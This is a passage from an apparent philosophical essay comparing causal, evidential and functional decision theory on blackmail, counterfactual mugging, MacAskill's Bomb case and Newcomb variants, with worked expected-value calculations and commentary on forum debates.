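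More generally, refusing is the better policy when ε is smaller than the demand divided by the damage. With Soares and Fallenstein's figures, and damage of exactly $150 million, refusing is better as long as the researcher wrongly expects payment from fewer than two refusers in three. Schwarz considers a demand for $1 from someone whom the secret would ruin. If we put ruin at $1,000,000, refusing is better only if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from fewer than one refuser in a million. So FDT refuses blackmail only for some combinations of demand, damage and accuracy.

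Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay the $1. He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and that the victim is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't protect her by building a reputation. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He also points out that in the scenario that makes refusing look good to FDT, nobody has sent a letter, so the agent isn't refusing anything. This is less awkward if FDT compares policies rather than acts, because a policy can be valuable for keeping its owner out of a situation. But that is a reason to carry out the policy in that situation only if one already accepts the ex ante standpoint, and Schwarz does not.

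Carlsmith describes a case of deterrence with the same structure. Aliens want to invade the Earth but will stay away if they predict that its defender would respond by pressing a button that destroys the planet. The defender would rather be enslaved than dead, but would much rather be free. The best plan may be to press the button if the aliens come, even though pressing it then would only make things worse. Carlsmith says that people who control real nuclear weapons face this sort of problem.

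Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents who choose policies do better than agents who choose acts after observing, whenever the two methods disagree. Their reason is that an agent choosing among policies can always pick the one that mimics the other method, while an agent choosing acts can't do the reverse. This is correct if "better" is judged before the observation. It doesn't hold afterwards for the 90 people with letters, who would have been $999,000 better off with the policy that mimics the other method.

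An agent who follows CDT can see the advantage of refusing if she thinks about it early enough. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she would pay for a chance to bind herself to refuse. But under CDT, she sees a benefit in binding herself only if doing so causes the blackmailer to predict differently. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a case they call retro blackmail, in which the researcher bases his prediction on a copy of the AI system's original source code. The system can rewrite itself after he has taken the copy but before he decides whether to release the virus. If it follows CDT, it will reason that rewriting itself now cannot change what the copy would do. If the copy would pay, he will release the virus anyway, and a system that has bound itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the system might spend $49 million to avoid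 being able to refuse.

### A message that only evidential theorists pay for

CDT and EDT agree about the hitchhiker and about mechanical blackmail, but they disagree about another case from Soares and Fallenstein, so there is more than one way to judge an act after the observation. In this case, a trading system gives a probability of 0.4% to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly whether the system would pay him $100 million if he asked. He sends a message only if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or if there is a scandal and the system will refuse. The message explains all this and asks for the money. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story about termites, which they call XOR blackmail because exactly one of two conditions must hold.

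Beforehand, refusing is the better policy. A system that would refuse has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million, for an expected loss of $600,000. A system that would pay has the same risk of a scandal and also hands over $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without one, for an expected loss of $100.2 million.

When the message arrives, EDT nevertheless recommends paying. Given the message, paying would mean that there was no scandal and the loss was $100 million, while refusing would mean that there was a scandal and the loss was $150 million. CDT recommends refusing, because paying can't prevent a scandal. The system's policy changes its chance of receiving the message, from 0.4% if it would refuse to 99.6% if it would pay, so the problem isn't separable. Yet the best plan is to refuse, which conflicts with EDT's advice after the message arrives but not with CDT's.

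### Counterfactual mugging

In the cases so far, an agent's policy affects what she is likely to observe. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which it does not. Omega, a predictor that the agent knows is completely honest, tells her that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks her for $100, and she must decide whether to pay. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails.

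Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. As Nesov puts it, "Nothing good happens if you do that."

Omega asks for the money half the time whatever the agent's policy is, so her policy doesn't affect what she observes. But the payment on heads depends on what she would have done on tails. This is the second kind of failure of separability, which we saw with the employer who paid his bonus on clear mornings. If the prediction were wrong as often as right, this link would disappear and paying would only lose her money. If Omega is right with probability r, a payer expects to receive $5,000 × r and to lose $50, while a refuser expects to receive $5,000 × (1 − r). Paying is the better policy when r is above 0.505, so Omega needs to be only slightly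 better than chance.

Nesov rules out several easy defenses of paying. The agent didn't know about the game until the coin had landed, so she couldn't have signed a contract fining her $1,000 for refusing. She will never see Omega again, so paying can't help her in later rounds. Nesov also assumes that the coin lands tails in nearly every branch of a quantum multiverse, so almost no other version of her collects the prize. Carlsmith replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi for the same reason, since if the digit is odd, it is odd in every branch. In his version, the policy of paying loses $1,000 on one outcome and gains $1,000,000 on the other, so it is worth $499,500 before anyone has worked out the digit.

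In counterfactual mugging, the agent who pays Omega loses $100 and knows that she will get nothing for it. By contrast, the hitchhiker who pays $1,000 is alive, and the person who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box walks away with a million. The agent who refuses after receiving a blackmail letter is in a similar position to the one who pays Omega, but she is there only because the predictor made a rare mistake. In counterfactual mugging, the coin lands against the agent half the time even if the predictor is perfect.

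The group comparison also differs from the one in transparent Newcomb, where two-boxers were $1,000 ahead among people who saw the same thing. Of a thousand people who would pay Omega, about 500 see tails and lose $100, and about 500 see heads and receive $10,000. Refusers are $100 better off than payers among those who see tails, but payers are $10,000 better off among those who see heads, although all they have done is receive the money. A defender of paying has to explain why an agent who sees tails should care about the people who saw heads, since she knows she isn't one of them.

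One commenter on Nesov's post argued that if Omega announced that it would have given you $10,000 but had predicted you would refuse to pay $100, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. On this argument, you should want to be that sort of person before you know which announcement is coming, and being that sort of person means paying when Omega asks. A second commenter replied that the two announcements are no longer equally likely, because the coin has already landed the wrong way. Both commenters are right about their own calculations, but they disagree about whether wanting to be someone who would pay means you should actually pay.

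The slogan that rational agents win doesn't settle it either. According to LessWrong's page on the problem, Nesov observed that the forum's motto, "Rationalists Should Win", could be taken as advice to keep the money. The page also reports Yudkowsky's view that most people say they would pay if Omega is a regular part of their environment and often makes such offers. But repetition changes the problem, because someone who plays every week can expect to collect $10,000 on some later flips that land heads, so paying is no longer a pure loss for her.

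The ex ante figure also depends on whom the agent might have met. Another commenter invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent gives probability n to meeting No-mega and 1 − n to meeting Omega, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − n) and refusing is worth $10,000 × n, so paying is the better policy only if n is below about 33%. A reader calculated this threshold in the comments as 9/29, or 31%, but had entered the $100 as $1,000.

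In a symmetric variant of the problem, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid on the other side. An agent who always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and one who never pays gets nothing. After either result, CDT recommends refusing, since paying now has no effect on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed differently. EDT may recommend paying, if what she does on heads is good evidence of what she would have done on tails. This variant is a stronger objection to the after-observation standpoint, at least in its causal form, because the agent who follows the best plan comes out ahead on both sides of the coin. In the original problem she comes out ahead on only one side, and the variant doesn't remove that difficulty.

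According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay, while those who follow UDT pay. The article lists the answer of Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory as undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss the case in their paper on FDT, but their formula recommends paying if Omega's prediction depends on the agent's decision function, because she still gives heads a one-half chance when weighing her options. An agent who used the same function but updated on the coin would keep her $100.

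### A bet that only honest losers can win

The same structure appears in a more familiar setting, a bet on a fair coin. Replying to MacAskill's critique of FDT, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined a good predictor who offers an agent this bet at favourable odds. The agent can demand $2 if she calls the coin correctly, and can either pay $1 or back out if she calls it wrongly. The predictor pays her the $2 only if he predicts that she would have paid after losing. Her choice affects nothing else in her life.

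She calls heads, and the coin lands tails. If the predictor is perfect, her policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 beforehand, and a policy of backing out was worth nothing. Now paying costs her $1. Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain what each act yields should take the one that yields most, so she should back out. The employee objected that following this principle would prevent her from cooperating with herself across the different ways the coin might land. An agent known to follow it could never collect on this bet, even though the bet favours her.

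As in counterfactual mugging, her chance of losing is fixed, but what she gets when she wins depends on what she would do if she lost. The odds are less generous than Omega's, so the predictor has to be more accurate for paying to be the better policy. If he is right with probability r, the expected value beforehand is r − 0.5 dollars for paying and 1 − r dollars for backing out, so paying is better only if he is right more than 75% of the time.

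Most people would probably think she should pay. But losers of ordinary bets have agreed to the terms and usually have a reputation or a conscience to consider, while Nesov's agent agreed to nothing. A promise can give someone a reason to pay that neither standpoint's calculation includes, so our approval of gamblers who pay is weak evidence for judging acts by the best plan. The bet is better evidence that the disagreement extends beyond strange offers from Omega, because the same structure can arise whenever people must trust each other to pay after a loss.

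Each pair of figures in the table gives the expected value of the best policy, followed by that of the alternative. The blackmail row uses the 0.09% error rate, and the last two rows assume a perfect predictor.

| Case | Best policy beforehand | Best act after the observation | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Pay (−$10,990 against −$990,000) | Keep the money | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |
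| Mechanical blackmail, letter received | Refuse (−$900 against −$1,000) | Pay | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Scandal message received | Refuse (−$600,000 against −$100.2 million) | Refuse by causal reckoning, pay by evidential | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging, tails | Pay ($4,950 against $0) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Coin bet, lost | Pay ($0.50 against $0) | Back out | Back out | Back out | Pay |

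## Why do critics say the functional agent does worse once the facts are seen?

In four of the five cases in that table, an agent who keeps to the best plan gives up money she could have kept once she knew the facts. FDT's defenders think a good plan sometimes requires this loss. Critics of FDT think she has chosen badly, and they support this with a measure of success and a general principle.

### Comparing agents who face the same choice

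The measure comes from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, which points out that someone who is already being blackmailed fares "dramatically better" by following CDT, and that someone who can see the million in the box also fares better. With the figures used so far, the advantage is $999,000 for the person being blackmailed and $1,000 for the person who sees the million.

In January 2019, a reader objected that followers of FDT seldom get into these situations, so FDT still comes out ahead. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population than purely selfish CDT agents, but he didn't think this was an adequate test of a decision theory. He preferred to compare how well the theories do in many different decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about", and he expected selfish CDT agents to do better on that test. He said he couldn't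 prove that his test was better.

To run such a test on transparent Newcomb, an experimenter would put a thousand followers of each theory in front of full boxes and another thousand of each in front of empty ones. She would have to fill the boxes herself, ignoring the forecasts, because the predictor would give nearly all the CDT agents an empty box. This would replace P(o | π), the chance of an observation given the agent's policy, with a P(o) that is the same for everyone. FDT's advantage in transparent Newcomb comes entirely from the difference between the two, so the test removes it. In counterfactual mugging, the test leaves out FDT's winnings for a different reason, which is that people who see heads have no decision to make, so their $10,000 is not a result in any decision problem.

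CDT could hardly do badly on a test like this, because a CDT agent who knows what each act will bring her always takes the act that brings the most, and nobody in her position can do better. The test is therefore a clear statement of the after-observation standpoint, but not independent evidence for it. Schwarz's underlying reason for the standpoint is that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice is right. He wrote in May 2020 that this assumption is intuitively plausible and that he had found no convincing argument against it.

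Schwarz also describes a case, Procreation, in which he thinks FDT agents do worse even on average. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would rather exist miserably than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children. A man who follows CDT and has the same father stays childless and has a much better life. Among people who exist to make the choice, those who follow CDT are better off, and Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents come out ahead. They do come out ahead if possible sons who are never born are counted as people who scored zero.

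Procreation also differs from the blackmail case because the man's disposition did nothing to bring about his birth, whereas someone known to refuse blackmail can benefit from her own disposition. An engineer designing the man to have a good life would not build him to follow FDT.

### Guaranteed Payoffs and the bomb

MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, implies that the loser of the coin bet should back out. It applies only when the agent is certain of the state of the world and of the utility each act would give her. CDT, EDT and FDT disagree about how to calculate expected utility, but MacAskill says that under certainty there is no need to calculate it. He therefore thinks any plausible decision theory has to satisfy the principle.

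His example of FDT violating it is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent to predict her choice. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take Left. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion forecasts. She left a note saying that she expected the agent to take Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life and is the last person in the universe. She will never meet anyone again or face another choice that someone has predicted.

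CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. MacAskill says that FDT recommends taking Left.

To calculate the value of each policy beforehand, write D for the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for the agent as burning to death. If her policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb there, she will see one only if the predictor makes a mistake, so her expected loss is D divided by a trillion trillion (10²⁴). If her policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb, she is almost certain to see one and lose $100. Left is the better policy when

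D / 10²⁴ < $100

that is, when D is less than about $10²⁶. This is roughly a trillion times what the whole world produces in a year. If D is $10 million, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of a thousandth of a trillionth of a cent.

People accept small risks of death for small benefits all the time, so they don't treat death as infinitely bad. This answers the objection that D is infinite because no amount of money could make up for being burned to death, and that FDT therefore recommends Right. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a risk of one in a trillion trillion corresponds to driving less than the width of an atom. Anyone who would drive across town to save $100 has to agree that Left is the better policy.

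Bomb has the same structure as mechanical blackmail, with the bomb in place of the letter, the $100 in place of the demand, and death in place of the publication of the secret. Refusing to pay the blackmailer was the better policy when her error rate was below the demand divided by the damage. By the same rule, refusing to pay the $100 is the better policy in Bomb if death counts as less than $10²⁶ of damage. MacAskill made the damage horrible but the error rate so low that refusing is still the best plan.

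Critics know this arithmetic and still think that the verdict on Bomb refutes FDT. The agent can see the bomb, and she knows that Left will kill her and that Right will cost her $100. MacAskill's stipulations remove the usual reasons for sticking to a harmful plan. She has no reputation to protect, she will face no later predictor, and her example will benefit nobody else. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation to take Left much more implausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. Those theories disagree about ordinary Newcomb's problem, but both recommend Right in Bomb, so the objection does not depend on accepting either.

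One might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything she sees. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near certainty. The agent here needs much less than that. If D is $10 million, by the after-observation calculation she should pay the $100 as long as the chance that the bomb is real exceeds one in 100,000.

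### What the predictor has to forecast

The predictor's note complicates the case. A commenter on MacAskill's post asked what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, the prediction was about what the agent would do without seeing one, so taking Right after seeing a bomb doesn't make a bomb more likely, and FDT recommends Right. Another commenter, on the August 2025 post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, pointed out that a predictor who always left a truthful note would always be wrong about an agent who always does the opposite of what the note predicts.

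These gaps are real, but critics can fill them as Yudkowsky and Soares did for transparent Newcomb, by having the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to one particular observation. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, the July 2026 post that described the debate as an impasse, gives a repaired version called Bomb*. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. The $100 cost of taking Right is replaced by a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. FDT recommends Left in this version. The arithmetic above assumes this kind of forecast.

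### Demski's demand for a construction

Demski accepts that UDT takes Left, as does FDT so far as it agrees with UDT, but denies that this is bizarre. Replying to MacAskill, Demski proposed that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which Demski calls the problem's "construction". Demski would then score agents on how they do over the whole construction, including the outcomes that the story doesn't describe. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor and her error rate, and an agent with the policy of taking Left keeps her $100 nearly every time.

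This is the opposite of Schwarz's test, which ignores how the problem came about. It also limits where Guaranteed Payoffs applies. Demski suggests that a version of FDT could accept the principle for problems that start with no uncertainty, but Bomb must start with some because the predictor can err.

The demand is reasonable as a rule for comparing agents. Suppose a prankster puts a bomb in Left for everybody, without making any forecast. The agent would see the same bomb and the same two boxes, but the policy of taking Left would now be fatal every time, and UDT would recommend Right. So we can't tell how well a policy does from the boxes and the bomb alone; we also need to know how the bomb got there. Demski says that CDT and EDT would treat a bare choice between the bomb and the $100 as the same problem as Bomb, whereas FDT treats it as radically different.

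But this also sharpens the critics' complaint. If the agent sees the bomb before anyone has told her about the predictor, she reaches for Right. If she then reads about the predictor and its error rate, she changes to Left, although what she has read doesn't change what is in either box or what will happen if she takes it. A critic can accept Demski's rule for scoring policies and still ask why an agent should burn to death to belong to the group with the higher score.

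Demski compares the agent to a gambler who took a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, lost, and now complains that the bet was unreasonable. The comparison would be fair if the agent had already chosen Left before learning of the bomb. But the agent in Bomb can still pay $100 and live, whereas a gambler who has lost can't take back her bet. The agent is more like the woman who called heads, saw tails, and has yet to decide whether to pay.

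### If the predictor is never wrong

The reader who challenged Schwarz in 2019 had another argument, which applies to predictors who never make mistakes. If a perfect blackmailer threatens only people who will pay, then anyone who receives a threat will pay, so no FDT agent could receive the letter, refuse and suffer. The reader concluded that nearly all the situations in which FDT seemed to do worse were logically impossible, and that we shouldn't judge a theory by its results in impossible situations.

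Schwarz replied that he had meant his predictors to be fallible, so a CDT agent could outperform an FDT agent in his cases. This answers the objection to his examples, and to Bomb as well. But the reader was right about perfect predictors. If the error rate in Bomb were exactly zero, the policy of taking Left would cost nothing and would never kill anybody. Anyone who says that an agent with this policy would burn has to imagine her seeing a bomb that the predictor would never have placed.

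A defender of UDT who commented on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (Heighn, 2021) explained why it can make sense to ask what an agent would do in an impossible situation. A computer function has a definite output for every permitted input, even one it never receives, and a predictor can work out that output and act on it. Another commenter, Said Achmiz, replied that a function that nobody calls returns nothing. The defender is right that a fact about the program can settle what it would return, and all the stories about predictors rely on such facts. It doesn't follow that an agent who sees a bomb should doubt that she is really in front of one. In Bomb, the predictor sometimes errs, so an agent who will take Left can really face the bomb.

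Before the agent sees the bomb, the expected loss from taking Left shrinks towards zero as the predictor's error rate falls, so an error rate of one in a trillion trillion is practically the same as zero. After she has seen the bomb, she faces the same choice between burning and losing $100 whether the predictor errs half the time or once in a trillion trillion forecasts. The critics' example becomes impossible only if the error rate is exactly zero.

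### Can it matter that the situation is rare?

Heighn's main reply to MacAskill is that people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. Out of a trillion trillion such people, all but one keep their $100. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes another forum member, Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's argument to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. We should judge passengers by what they knew when they boarded. The August 2025 post also puts the chance of a mistake at about zero, but its main argument is that the agent might be the predictor's simulation.

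The passengers didn't know that their plane would crash, but the agent in Bomb is like a passenger at the gate who knows for certain that it will and can still walk away. Achmiz argued similarly that the agent isn't uncertain about anything that matters. When Heighn answered that people who take Left don't end up in front of a bomb, Achmiz replied that the agent is already in front of one in the story, so the probability of that is now about 1. Heighn then called the story contradictory, arguing that it also has no bomb if she takes Left. That misreads the story, in which there is no bomb if the predictor *expects* her to take Left, and the predictor can be wrong.

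The rarity of the situation can still matter in two ways to an agent who is already in it. One is as evidence about herself. Suppose that before looking, she thought she was equally likely to take either box if she saw a bomb. Once she sees one, the probability that she will take Left drops to about one in a trillion trillion. Almost everyone who sees the bomb pays and lives. She can infer that she will probably pay too, but that isn't a reason to pay.

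She could also treat the bomb as evidence about whether the story she was told is true. If she was confident that she would take Left, a bomb in Left is so unlikely that she should suspect someone has lied to her about the predictor. Achmiz said he would doubt the predictor's record sooner than the bomb in front of him. A commenter on the August 2025 post added that even slight uncertainty about the set-up would usually make Right the better choice for an FDT agent too.

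We can calculate how slight the doubt can be. Suppose D is $10 million, and beforehand she gives probability q that the story is false and someone tossed a fair coin to decide whether to put a bomb in Left. If her policy is to take Left regardless, her expected loss is about q × $5 million. If her policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb, her expected loss is about $100. Right is the better policy whenever q is above about one in 50,000. Most people who heard such a story would doubt it far more than that, so given their probabilities, FDT would agree with the critics.

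Readers may therefore be horrified at taking Left partly because they sensibly refuse to believe in the predictor. But MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no such doubts, and then the rarity of her situation gives her no practical reason to take Left. The rarity only reduces the weight of her death in a calculation made from her standpoint before she looked. She needs a reason to keep using that calculation, and the small weight isn't one.

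FDT's defenders can't always rely on the cases where its agents lose being rare. In counterfactual mugging, half of the people who would pay Omega see tails and lose $100, but paying is still the best plan.

### The objection in 2026

In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated the case against FDT in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He repeats the Bomb case and says its rarity doesn't matter, because FDT tells the agent to set herself on fire when she knows she will gain nothing by it. Some defenders had told him that "for no benefit" was a loaded phrase, since she benefits from having a decision procedure that takes Left. He replied that she knows what will happen when she acts, and that there is no benefit in it.

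Bentham's Bulldog also gives a new case in which the bad situation is common. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy predicts whether each sleeper, thirty years after waking, would painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. She wakes only those she predicts would. Thirty years later, a woman who was woken has to decide whether to cut off her leg. Bentham's Bulldog says that FDT recommends doing it, and that this is crazy because she is already awake.

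If waking up adds W in value and losing the leg subtracts L, the policy of cutting is worth 0.999 × (W − L) and the policy of refusing is worth 0.001 × W. Cutting is the better policy if W is more than about 1.001 times L, so waking up only has to be worth slightly more than the leg. 99.9% of the people with the cutting policy wake up and have to carry it out, so defenders can't say that these people almost never face the choice.

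The case is a gruesome version of Parfit's hitchhiker, with the leg in place of the $1,000 and thirty years in place of the drive to the city. Many people who recoil from giving up the leg would pay the driver. They can point out that the driver receives the money while nobody gains from the leg, but that difference doesn't affect either the best-plan calculation or Guaranteed Payoffs.

Achmiz rejects Left without accepting Guaranteed Payoffs, under which the hitchhiker should keep her $1,000. When Heighn asked him about the hitchhiker, he said that he would pay, because he would have received his life in return for a much smaller sum. In Bomb, he would give up his life and would have received nothing. If taking Left is wrong, Bomb proves that an agent shouldn't always follow the best plan, but following the plan may still be right when she has benefited from it herself.

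### Taking Left out of loyalty

The July 2026 post tries to keep FDT's recommendations while giving up the claim that they are rational. It proposes that people make "the great commitment", a general resolution to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to doing. Decision theory would then cover which acts are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" would cover how to bind one's future self to acts that are not rational. The author prefers a different framing but thinks critics would accept this one more easily.

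*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* follows a man through Bomb who has made the commitment. He works out that his past self would have chosen Left, because committing to Right would almost certainly have meant a few hours of cleaning, while committing to Left would have meant a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. He weeps, curses the predictor and reaches for the glitter bomb, but takes Left because he couldn't bear to betray his past self.

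This makes it easier to imagine a real person taking Left, but it does so by giving him a motive that MacAskill's agent lacks. If he would hate himself for taking Right, then taking Right leaves him with self-hatred as well as a few hours of cleaning. The proposal also concedes the critics' main point, that taking Left is irrational for someone looking at the bomb. And it doesn't apply to an agent who never made a commitment. In the comments on MacAskill's critique, one reader suggested that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Another replied that she could still say she had not in fact committed, so Right was the rational choice. The first reader agreed, but under FDT she should still take Left.

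## Does regret after the observation count against a plan?

Someone who pays Omega $100 after seeing tails will probably wish she had kept the money. Critics can turn that wish into an argument against her policy:

1. A rational agent does not make choices that she can foresee wishing undone.
2. An agent who pays Omega, or who leaves $1,000 behind in a transparent box, will wish her choice undone, and she can foresee this.
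3. So a policy of paying Omega, or of leaving the $1,000, is irrational.

The argument is attractive because it can be stated without mentioning standpoints, and both sides seem to accept its first premise. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that one of FDT's merits is that its followers avoid decisions "they will immediately regret". But people can regret several different things, and the argument works for only some of them.

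### What the payer might regret

*The meaning of "darn it!"* (2015) points out that "regret" has a fixed use in one rule of decision theory, the minimax rule, and many possible meanings outside it. Under that rule, an agent's regret is the gap between what she gets and the most she could have got in the same state of the world, and she picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Even this technical notion gives either answer in counterfactual mugging, depending on when she applies it. If she applies it before the coin toss, her options are policies. Paying risks a regret of $100 and refusing risks a regret of $10,000, so she should pay. If she applies it after tails, her options are the acts still open to her, and only paying brings any regret, so she should refuse.

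A woman who has paid Omega could regret three things, in the ordinary sense of the word. She could regret her bad luck, since she would have been $10,100 better off if the coin had landed heads. She could regret the act, wishing she had kept her $100 once the coin had landed tails. Or she could regret the policy, thinking that, given the chances before the toss, she was wrong to be someone who would pay.

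Regret at bad luck doesn't count against her, because everyone who loses a good bet feels it. She has no reason to regret the policy, which had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. The argument therefore depends on regret at the act.

People usually regret an act because of something they learned afterwards. An investor, for example, wishes she had sold her shares last week because she has since seen the price fall. The woman who pays Omega learns nothing new after paying, since she already knew that the coin had landed tails and that she would get nothing in return. If she judges acts by what the agent has observed, she would have thought paying was a mistake and wouldn't have paid. If she judges them by whether they follow the best plan, she approved of paying then and still does. Premise 2 is true only of someone who uses one standard when she pays and the other when she looks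 back.

Many real people would be divided in this way and would regret paying. But a critic of FDT needs to claim that a thoroughgoing functional decision theorist *ought* to regret it. The obvious reason is that she should have judged the act by what she had seen, which is the conclusion the argument was supposed to support.

### A principle against foreseeable regret

Premise 1 is vague about what it takes to foresee a regret. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, gave it a precise form. He called it Piaf's maxim, after Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien", and modelled it on a principle about belief from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Under van Fraassen's principle, your probability for something now should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have for it later. Arntzenius's version for desires, Desire Reflection, reads

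Des₁(X) = E₁( Des₂(X) )

where Des₁(X) is how desirable you find X now, Des₂(X) is how desirable you will find it later, and E₁ is your present expectation. Suppose you would pay 10 cents today to have coffee rather than orange juice in two days' time, but you know that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to change the order back. A merchant could apparently take 20 cents from you and leave you with the juice you started with. Arntzenius allows that you might see this coming and refuse the first trade, but he still finds such a foreseeable switch deeply worrying.

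His argument needs only a weaker principle, that merely updating on evidence should never cause a violation. In support, he imagines a friend who started with your probabilities and utilities and has since learned more. The friend can't tell you what he has learned but can advise you. He argues that you should surely follow the friend's advice, and that your better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend.

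The weak principle doesn't forbid paying Omega. The policy of paying is worth $10,000 after heads and costs $100 after tails. Before the toss it is worth the average of these outcomes, $4,950, as Desire Reflection requires. The agent can foresee only an even chance of wishing she had a different policy, as can anyone who bets on a coin toss at good odds.

Transparent Newcomb is a harder case. The best policy is to take only box B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty. Before looking, an agent values this policy $979,010 above always taking both boxes. If she updates after looking, she will prefer taking both when box B is full, and the two policies will give her the same amount when it is empty. So she can know in advance that nothing she might see will make her favour the plan she favours now.

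Arntzenius finds this kind of reversal in EDT, even when the box is opaque. In his version of Newcomb's problem, Mary can take an opaque box that holds $10 or nothing, or take it together with a box that holds $1. The predictor is right 90% of the time. She types her choice into a computer, and an hour later someone reads it and pays her. In between, she sees what the boxes hold, though she no longer fully trusts her memory of what she typed. Before she looks, her expected payoff under EDT is $9 for the opaque box alone and $2 for both boxes. But when she types, she can already predict that after she looks, both boxes will be worth $1 more to her than the opaque box alone, whatever she sees.

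The reversal happens because EDT uses probabilities conditional on the act. Mary starts with a 90% probability that the opaque box is full if she takes it alone. After she looks, that probability will be 100% or 0%, and it will average 50% if she initially thought her two choices equally likely. CDT uses her unconditional probabilities for the contents, which do average out to their present values. Arntzenius shows that causal decision theorists therefore satisfy the weak principle, provided they describe the possible causal situations in enough detail.

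FDT did not yet have that name, but it passes the same test. A functional agent doesn't update on what she sees before weighing her options, so in transparent Newcomb she values leaving the $1,000 at $979,010 more than taking it, both before and after she sees the full box. The principle counts against EDT and against anyone who plans like a functional theorist and then chooses like a causal one, but not against someone who carries out her plan and never changes her valuation.

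The better-informed friend also doesn't have to advise taking both boxes. He will if he updates, but a friend who follows FDT will see the million and still tell her to leave the $1,000. Greene discusses a similar idea from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, that you should choose an option now if you can tell you would think it best whatever full information revealed. Greene observes that one-boxers can accept this, because it requires only that a theory give the same answer whether the box is opaque or transparent. CDT and FDT both do this, but EDT doesn't.

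### The bets on the Red Sox

Arntzenius also answered the taunt that causal theorists can't be so smart if they aren't rich, using a case in which evidential theorists lose money. Mary now bets repeatedly on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and is sure the Yankees will win 90% of them. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet.

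If Mary hears that she will lose, she bets on the Red Sox because she would rather lose $1 than $2. She also bets on them if she hears that she will win, because she would rather win $2 than $1. She loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal theorist who treats the result of the game as the state of the world ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and makes an average of 70 cents a game. An agent who compared the two policies beforehand would also bet on the Yankees.

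Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, make two objections, one of which is that the example is subtly incoherent. They draw on Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe in backward causation. A difficulty arises if Mary resolves to back the Yankees if she hears that she will lose her bet, and the Red Sox if she hears that she will win it. Whenever the Yankees are going to win, the predictor then has no true prediction to give her. The example works only if Mary doesn't try this, but Arntzenius can reply that an evidential theorist never would.

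They also object that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong population of acts. An evidential theorist could say that Mary should compare herself only with people who have heard the same announcement. Among people told they will win, those who back the Red Sox get $1 more than those who back the Yankees, and the same is true among people told they will lose. The Red Sox backers do worse overall only because they hear "you will lose" nine times out of ten. This is Simpson's paradox, as in transparent Newcomb.

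The defence is consistent, but it amounts to adopting the after-observation standpoint. An evidential theorist who relies on it can still ask why causal theorists aren't rich in ordinary Newcomb, where nobody makes an observation before choosing. But she can't object that people who take both boxes in the transparent version end up poor, and she takes both herself.

Arntzenius relies on that agreement when he imagines a predictor who rewards people who "insanely" take only one box after seeing the contents of both. These people end up richer than causal and evidential theorists, but he thinks this hardly shows that they are more rational. This is an effective reply to evidential theorists, because they also think the one-boxers are making a mistake. But defenders of FDT think the one-boxers are right, and calling the choice insane gives them no reason to change their minds.

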